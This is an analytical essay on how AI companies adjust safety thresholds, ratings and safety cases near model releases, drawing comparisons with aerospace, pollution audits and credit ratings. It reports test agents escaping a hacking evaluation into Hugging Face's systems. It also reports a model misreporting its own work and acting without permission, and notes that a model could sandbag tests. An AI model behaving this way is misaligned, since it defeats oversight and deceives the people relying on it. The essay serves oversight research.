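Anthropic's older policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These included security measures to stop certain groups from stealing the model. Until 14 May 2025, the only group the policy explicitly excluded from this requirement was "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a foreign state. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

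This was a rewritten criterion, the fifth of the six ways to unblock a launch. In the policy's change log, Anthropic defends it by arguing that a weapons disaster would probably come from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It says they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It adds that few employees would be able to steal the model.

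The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, but the one about employees is weaker. Having few possible thieves makes theft less likely but no less harmful, because a single thief could pass a copy to many other people, and Anthropic could not repair or withdraw it.

Given the timing, Anthropic may have found that it could not meet the old standard, or it may have read the wording closely for the first time because it was about to apply it. Knowing whether the company's security would have met the earlier wording would help to distinguish these explanations, but the change log does not contain that information. It also contains no mention of a new test or incident.

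Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, but it applied ASL-3 as a precaution because it could not rule this out. It also narrowed what ASL-3 required within about a week of that decision.

### Asking the staff

The older policy had another threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had addressed the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. The company's automated tests became less useful as models approached perfect scores, so it also asked its employees whether a model had crossed the threshold.

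In February 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document of test results that accompanies a release, described a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. The sample is so small that, even if Anthropic had picked it at random, about one in six of their colleagues could disagree and the survey would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding no one who did (0.83^16).

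The system card for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that one of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic wrote that it suspected a clarifying conversation would reduce those numbers, as it had for the previous release, but that it had not held one this time.

People do misread survey questions, so a follow-up can improve the answers. But if Anthropic questioned only the staff who gave the worrying answer, the re-review would be one-sided, because the count of worrying answers could only fall. Some of those who answered no may also have misread the question, and the company would learn this only by asking them too.

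Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem in February 2026, when it wrote on its policy page that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The disputed rating therefore saved Anthropic little work, since the company still produced much of what a higher rating would have required.

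METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) later received an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It published separate reviews of the original and a revised version, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. Readers can therefore see how METR's opinion changed as Anthropic edited the argument, which they could not do with the largely blacked-out review of Orion's heat shield.

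In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the use of staff surveys in Anthropic's argument about automated research, citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it.

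### From "low" risk to a threshold met

By then Anthropic had replaced the threshold, which was based on entry-level researchers. It did so on 24 February 2026, two weeks after admitting that it could not easily rule out a model having crossed the old threshold. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

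Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as doubling the earlier rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power together made training nine times as effective each year, the doubled rate would be 81 times a year (9 × 9), not 18. The company must observe or expect a doubled rate, AI must plausibly account for much of it, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

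Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI restores it to the old pace, research is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic reasoned that a steady pace gives no particular reason to expect runaway progress. The distinction is fair, but the revision also made the threshold harder to reach, and it came a month before the next risk report.

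That report appeared on 14 August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products. The company said AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. If that estimate was right, Anthropic would have been below the threshold even on the broader reading, so the July revision did not decide the outcome.

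Some of Anthropic's conclusions were unfavourable to the company. It raised its rating for the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also took a worse view of an earlier weapons risk after disclosing that it had failed to notice a gap in its safeguards for eleven months. Its rating for automated research stayed at "low", although the post's author thought Anthropic sounded less sure of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents at length, had been sceptical of them, but changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* because the company had revealed alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. Around the same time, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

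In its November 2026 review of the August report, METR said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration of research. METR had also used internal data for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up.

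Five days after METR published that estimate, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic said it had based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

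METR's estimate is close to Anthropic's statement, but METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, while the threshold covers AI capabilities as a whole. Anthropic's models may also have started improving faster between July, when the August report's coverage ended, and October. That could explain why the company changed its view of the threshold, but not METR's complaint, which was about the August report itself. The order of events does not show whether the company was influenced by METR's work or by its legal duty to give investors accurate information.

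If METR is right about August, Anthropic's rating had become outdated without anyone lowering it. The closest parallel is Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS. The consequences differ, because Anthropic's threshold no longer blocks a release by itself. When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic commits to seek an outside review whenever it heavily redacts a risk report about that model, and its promises about delay in the two competitive situations also apply.

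### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is the situation that worried Anthropic. In the announcement, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

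The clause would let OpenAI rewrite a criterion, but the company would have to announce the change, and others could check whether it had. The judgement about overall risk is harder to check, because OpenAI would be assessing the effect of its own release. The clause has some logic, because releasing a dangerous ability adds less danger when anyone can already get it from a rival. But if several companies adopted the same clause, each could use another's release to justify its own, even though none would have lowered its standards first.

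Fortune reported that safety experts were divided over the framework as a whole, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all. When OpenAI cleared GPT-6 Astra, its most dangerous model so far, for release in September 2026, it argued that the safeguards were sufficient and did not rely on the clause or cite a rival.

### Did OpenAI apply its own cyber threshold?

The first dispute was over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of its two levels. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had skipped them. California law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group said OpenAI had broken the law. Fortune reported that month that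 OpenAI had replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work on its own for long periods, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company was confident it had complied.

The model kept its High label, and the dispute was over what that label required. OpenAI either avoided a requirement by interpreting it, if the Midas Project's reading is correct, or followed a badly written rule, if its own reading is. A company that both writes and interprets a rule can settle such a question in its own favour, regardless of which reading is better.

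That summer, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym when they broke out of it and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. According to its chief scientist, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The low estimate therefore led OpenAI to skip the monitoring that could have shown the estimate was wrong. This is close to the sixth way, in which nobody opens a finding, though it need not involve any wish to avoid one.

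OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. Its new system checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model reads or writes, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost.

Astra, a different model, was still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the higher level, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it thought no longer suited the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for a release.

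The evidence for the rating was strong. OpenAI's framework defines a Critical model as one that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In tests led by experts, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to take full control. OpenAI did not choose a lower label, although one would have been more convenient. It used a definition it had published in April 2025, long before it tested Astra.

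The order of the announcements is open to some criticism. OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical. The company applied that label to Astra on the day it declared the safeguards sufficient, so the model was never officially Critical without them. But OpenAI had acted weeks earlier on its suspicion that Astra had reached that level. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the biggest on 28 August.

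The case for the safeguards depended more on judgement. When tested with requests meant to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve got past the model's own training and had to be stopped by other layers, including automatic filters and limits on who could use its strongest hacking abilities.

OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard problem, as the agents had done at Hugging Face. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but if there were 100 tests, for example, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The test also doesn't cover other kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*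 (2026) lists outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research in its contents, so others also examined the model's alignment.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

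Saachi Jain told The Wall Street Journal why OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that in tests, the model was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

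OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model is the clearest case so far of a finding that blocked the release of a finished AI model. The company could have released it anyway by calling the deception a quality problem, warning users about it, or accepting the risk and promising a correction in the next version. It also had commercial reasons to launch, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

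The findings were about behaviour, whereas the High and Critical levels measure dangerous abilities. OpenAI had recently added a second kind of check. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* described a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model had to pass before staff could use it internally.

Two things limit what outsiders can conclude from the case. OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable, so it lost less by giving up this one than NASA would have by giving up a shuttle. Companies also have much more reason to publicise a launch they stopped than a rating they lowered. Safety checks therefore probably block releases less often than the known cases suggest, just as they fail less often than accident reports suggest.

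OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. Lower capability ratings do not explain the release, since OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical dangers, and High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller model launched with it, fell below High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on a form of deception, one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections from training to release, including alignment tests before internal use, and the company said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

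These facts fit a real repair, but the capability ratings cannot confirm one because they do not measure honesty or respect for permission. It would be most useful to compare the two models' scores on the tests GPT-6.1 failed, using the same pass mark. OpenAI fixed the problem if GPT-6.2 scored better and the pass mark had not changed, but it rewrote the criterion if the scores were similar and the pass mark had changed. The seven-week gap does not favour either explanation, since OpenAI could have been working on GPT-6.2 long before it cancelled GPT-6.1.

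### Three dismissed safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

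The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts may overlap, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule fairly or selectively. Judging what happened requires knowing what the researchers shared, what their permissions allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. The announcement came 11 days after the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but neither account connects the two events.

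The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. At Thiokol and Boeing, the most useful warnings came from engineers who questioned a rating inside the company, and outsiders learned of those warnings only after people had died. If staff at an AI company become unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator, some may say less than the rules allow, and the evaluator would then hear fewer of their doubts about a rating. Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards on site, under protocols for talking with employees and settling disputes.

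## What does this record predict for frontier AI safety cases?

AI developers increasingly have to argue that a powerful model is safe, as well as test it. Google DeepMind does this in safety cases and Anthropic does it in risk reports. At the pump company, changing one of two database fields could unblock the release. A safety case depends on many judgements, and changing any of several can unblock a release while the test result stays on file.

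### The parts of a safety case

AI researchers borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts. The scope covers the model, its safeguards and how people will use it. The objective is a level of safety, such as less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. Arguments explain why the model meets the objective, and evidence supports the arguments. Reviewers should assume that the model is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, a rule that Thiokol's managers stopped applying the night before Challenger's launch.

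In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments into four kinds by comparing an AI model to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who couldn't steal anything. In a control argument, the robber is in jail, and in a trustworthiness argument, the robber is someone who doesn't steal. In a deference argument, a security chief vouches that the diamond is safe. For AI, the security chief would be another AI system whose judgement people had reason to trust.

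Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute on an inability argument about hacking. In simplified form, it has these steps:

- **Top claim:** releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
- **Supporting claim:** the model cannot make a technical non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
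- **Testable claim:** the model scores below the apprentice level on a set of hacking puzzles.
- **Evidence:** the scores, with reasons to think that the puzzles resemble real attacks and that testers got the model's best performance.

The template also lists doubts, called "defeaters", beside the steps they could undermine. One is that evaluators may pick tasks the model does badly on, possibly because of commercial pressure to release it. Another is that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model already on the market.

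An inability argument fails once the model has the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes basing the case on safeguards at that point. The company has also published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model is not stealthy enough, or not aware enough of its own situation, to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. An outside team examined that case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The team praised its clear structure but found no definition of "severe harm", and couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide anything or had written it only as research.

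### A failed test two weeks before release

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in two weeks. Its safety case claims that the model cannot take over a corporate network on its own. To test this, the company gives the model ten attempts at a simulated network, and three or more successes block the release. The model succeeds three times.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had a similar result. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish it.

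The invented company could change the test setup. The institute allowed Mythos 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still improving at that limit, so a smaller allowance would probably produce fewer successes. The company could argue that few criminals would pay for more. Or an engineer might notice that in one successful run, the model found a password left in the simulation by mistake. Discarding that run would lower the score to two out of nine. This may be right, but only if the engineer also checks the seven failures for mistakes that held the model back.

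The company could more simply raise the threshold for blocking the release to six successes, arguing that criminals have little use for a tool that usually fails. But if each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and failures go unnoticed, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The threat model, a description of who might do what to whom, leaves more room for argument. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and it could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. The invented company could therefore narrow its claim to "well-defended networks". The new claim might be true, but it would leave out small, poorly secured firms, which the institute thought Mythos could attack. People also disagreed about the published evidence on Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted that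 sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

If the company leaves the claim alone, it can argue that safeguards make up for the model's ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how to estimate whether they do. Testers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long it takes them. A mathematical model combines those times with estimates, some from expert surveys, of how long real attackers would persist, and calculates the expected harm. Suppose the company's limit is two expected deaths a year, and it estimates ten without safeguards. The safeguards must then prevent at least 80 percent of the harm. If analysts estimate that the safeguards prevent 75 percent, the expected harm is 2.5 deaths a year and the release stays blocked, but if they estimate 85 percent, it is 1.5 and the release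 can go ahead. A different survey of experts could change the estimate by that much.

Finally, the company can list the finding as a residual risk, a danger that remains after it has done what it can. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how, in older industries, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept such a risk or spend more on reducing it. This is the most open of the five changes if the entry still records that the model took over the network in three of ten attempts, but it is much less open if the entry mentions only "some cyber capability under test conditions".

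### Six predictions

If AI companies behave like the organisations in the older fields, their safety cases should show six patterns, none of which requires bad faith.

**Developers will retest mostly after failed results.** Some drug laboratories retested failed batches until they passed. The temptation to do this is greater with AI because test results vary from run to run. If the invented model's true success rate is 30 percent, a second set of ten runs has a 38 percent chance of producing fewer than three successes, too few to block it. If the model had scored two at first, nobody would have asked for a second set, even though it would have had a 62 percent chance of blocking the model.

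**Companies will loosen thresholds shortly before releases.** NASA and its contractor accepted more O-ring damage as flights produced more of it. People read a rule most closely when it is about to stop them, and may then notice real flaws in it as well as convenient ones. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before a release, which fits this pattern, but a single case is weak evidence. Changes can also fall close to releases by chance. If a company releases a model every 60 days, half of all randomly timed changes would fall in the 30 days before a release.

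**Accepted risks will pass into the next model's safety case without a new argument.** NASA's managers treated the foam strike on Columbia much as they had treated foam loss before the previous flight. After a release without an accident, an accepted risk seems to have been tested, and the paragraph accepting it is easy to reuse. AI writing tools make reuse even easier. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system, but AI-written documents can seem coherent even when nobody understands it.

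**Some safety cases will describe an earlier model than the one on sale.** Boeing made MCAS stronger without repeating its hazard analysis, and AI developers keep training a model after they start testing it. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Luck could explain that difference with so few attempts, but the later version also finished a second simulation that the earlier one could not. A safety case based on tests of the earlier version would have understated what the later one could do.

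**Teams will give safeguards just enough credit to meet the target.** Boeing relied on a questionable assumption to meet its target for MCAS, and restaurant inspection scores in Los Angeles cluster at the cutoff for an A. A team that knows it needs 80 percent may stop questioning its estimate once it gets 82. This is the most speculative of the six predictions, since the Boeing case is a single example and restaurant inspections are a distant comparison.

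**Serious doubts will drop out of the summaries that leaders read.** The O-ring briefing lost Thiokol's point about temperature before it reached NASA headquarters. People shorten a document by removing qualifications, and an executive with only an hour will probably read the short version.

| Prediction | Sign to look for | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Retests cluster on failures | Extra runs after narrow failures but not after narrow passes | Equal repetition of both |
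| Thresholds loosen near releases | More loosening just before releases than chance would produce | Changes at random times, or as much tightening as loosening |
| Accepted risks carry over | The same wording in successive cases and no new test | New evidence for each accepted risk |
| Cases lag behind models | Test results from a version older than the released one | Repeat tests after every significant change |
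| Safeguards get just enough credit | Estimates bunched just on the passing side of the limit | Widely spread estimates, including some that block a release |
| Doubts drop out of summaries | Serious doubts in the full case that leaders never received | The same serious doubts in both documents |

Anyone can check published policies for reworded thresholds and published reports for copied passages. The other signs are mostly in test logs and briefings that companies keep private, so a lack of public examples would not count against those predictions.

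### What makes AI harder, and what may make it easier

Engineers could measure a burnt O-ring to a thousandth of an inch. But three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so people who want a lower rating can honestly say the result is uncertain.

AI developers also write their own criteria. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that carmakers and aircraft software engineers have industry standards for how much checking a given danger requires, but frontier AI has none. They also calculated that, to be 95 percent confident in a conclusion from a small part of a cyber safety case, a developer would need 99.3 percent confidence in each of the seven independent steps behind it (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). They doubted that anyone could reach that level when some steps are forecasts.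 A full safety case has many more steps, so leaders will probably have to accept considerable doubt or pretend it isn't there.

Accident records can't settle the matter either. A developer would need about 30 million years of use without a disaster to show from experience alone that a model meets the one-in-ten-million objective. Airlines fly millions of hours on one design, but AI companies may replace a model within months. Short release cycles also leave less time to investigate a late finding, though they make it easier to skip a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

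AI developers have some advantages over NASA, such as being able to repeat a test for the price of the computing. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed, the range for the true rate narrows to between 21 and 40 percent. More runs don't help if the test itself is misleading. A simulation without defenders has the same weakness on every run, and a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform every time.

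A company can also release a model to a few customers first, watch how they use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. NASA had no such option after lift-off. In the example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, testers keep attacking the safeguards after release, and the developer has to correct a growing problem within a set period, with one month as a placeholder. This approach suits dangers that grow slowly, but a hacking tool can do its damage in hours. Once a company has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, it cannot take them back. Withdrawal also depends on managers being willing to switch off a product that customers are paying for, which is why Goemans and colleagues listed it as a doubt. The ability to withdraw a model should therefore count for little in a safety case unless the company has shown that it could and would do so in time.

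### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of safety cases, thinks they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. If a company asks its engineers to show that a system is safe, they will look for reasons to believe it is. Clymer and colleagues explain that she has also warned that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice the gaps. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which staff write elaborate arguments but do little to make the system safe, and gives the Nimrod as an example.

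Leveson's critics partly agree with her. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. Hobbs (2015) wrote in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers had found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. But Habli and colleagues reject other objections as based on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They concede that the evidence for safety cases is poor, but since this is true of most safety methods, they think it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed technical rules.

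The engineer Peter Ladkin (2014) raised that comparison in the thread *NYTimes* on a safety mailing list, asking why, if confirmation bias was such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs didn't suffer from it "in spades". A post in another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, added that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that its writer saw no systematic difference. Ladkin's example later became less reassuring, because the 737 MAX's hazard ratings went wrong under ordinary certification rules. That case supports the view that safety cases are not uniquely prone to the problem, but it also suggests that switching to rules would not solve it.

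AI developers can't rely on all of this defence. Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, reviewed the research on AI safety cases and found that most of it deals only with the decision to release a model, or covers development in little detail. They object that an aircraft is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. So the premise that Habli and colleagues called false for older industries is close to true for AI. If a team starts its safety case after the model is finished, it can revise the argument but can change little about the model.

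Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed that outside experts write a "risk case" describing how the model could cause a disaster, which officials would read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that British defence authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That is a reason to look at why the authorities rejected them, but it doesn't show that a risk case would fail to reveal problems missing from the safety case.

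The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case gives some idea of what critics can find. One of the company's premises was that people working under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two counterexamples, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 and a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike crash meets it and is enough to put the premise in doubt. The review took six people three months, each working about one day a week, and the invented company would have released its model long before a review at that pace was finished.

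## Does it help to give severity ratings to someone independent?

Independent reviewers are not always in a position to stop an unsafe launch. The outside team that examined Google DeepMind's safety case could criticise it freely but had no power over any release. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft, supported the sign-off without reading the reports.

If the pump company takes severity ratings away from its product manager, it has to decide who will appoint and pay the new severity owner, since a consultant whom the product manager hires by the month will want to be hired again. It also has to decide whether the owner sees the code and the pump's logs or only the tester's summary, and whether the owner can stop a release or only advise. Finally, it has to decide whether anyone, perhaps the chief executive, can overrule the owner, and whether that must be recorded.

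Researchers have the best evidence on appointment and pay, thanks to a large randomised trial.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

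The old system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. At that price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

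The trial covered 473 factories. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
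- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took measurements at factories under the old system, without warning the factories' auditors. Those auditors had reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just inside the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Restaurant scores in Los Angeles bunch similarly, but at the factories a second measurement confirmed that many of the readings just inside the limit were false.

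Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut that to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an accurate report. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group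 raise that group's average. When the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped, the fall shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. The bonuses may have mattered, because reported pollution jumped when they began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year might explain the jump. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who faced checks but needed the factory's business next year would still have a reason to be lenient.

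The Gujarat auditors could only report their findings to the regulator, which had the power to act on them. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about one in ten factories. An independent adviser can evidently change behaviour if the people who read the advice have power and sometimes use it.

The result may not fully apply to severity ratings. A large gap between two people's measurements of the same chimney suggests that one of them is wrong, but two engineers can disagree in good faith about whether a fault is critical. A second opinion then reveals the disagreement without settling it. Such checks should work better for the test results behind a rating than for the rating itself.

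### Bond ratings after borrowers began to pay

A credit rating is more like a severity rating than a smoke measurement is, because it is a judgement about how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies once charged investors, who wanted to know which bonds were risky. Later they began to charge issuers, the companies that sell the bonds and want good ratings for them. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in 1974.

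In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the gap to separate the effect of payment from changes in the bonds, by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bond. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began to charge issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower quality, where it had more to gain by pleasing the issuer.

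S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, which would make the higher ratings that followed more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) takes roughly this view. It reports that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, and reinterprets the higher ratings as more informative. Ratings could become more informative if companies that pay for them also share more of their accounts. Neither study disputes that ratings rose when the payer changed, but they disagree about whether ratings rose too far.

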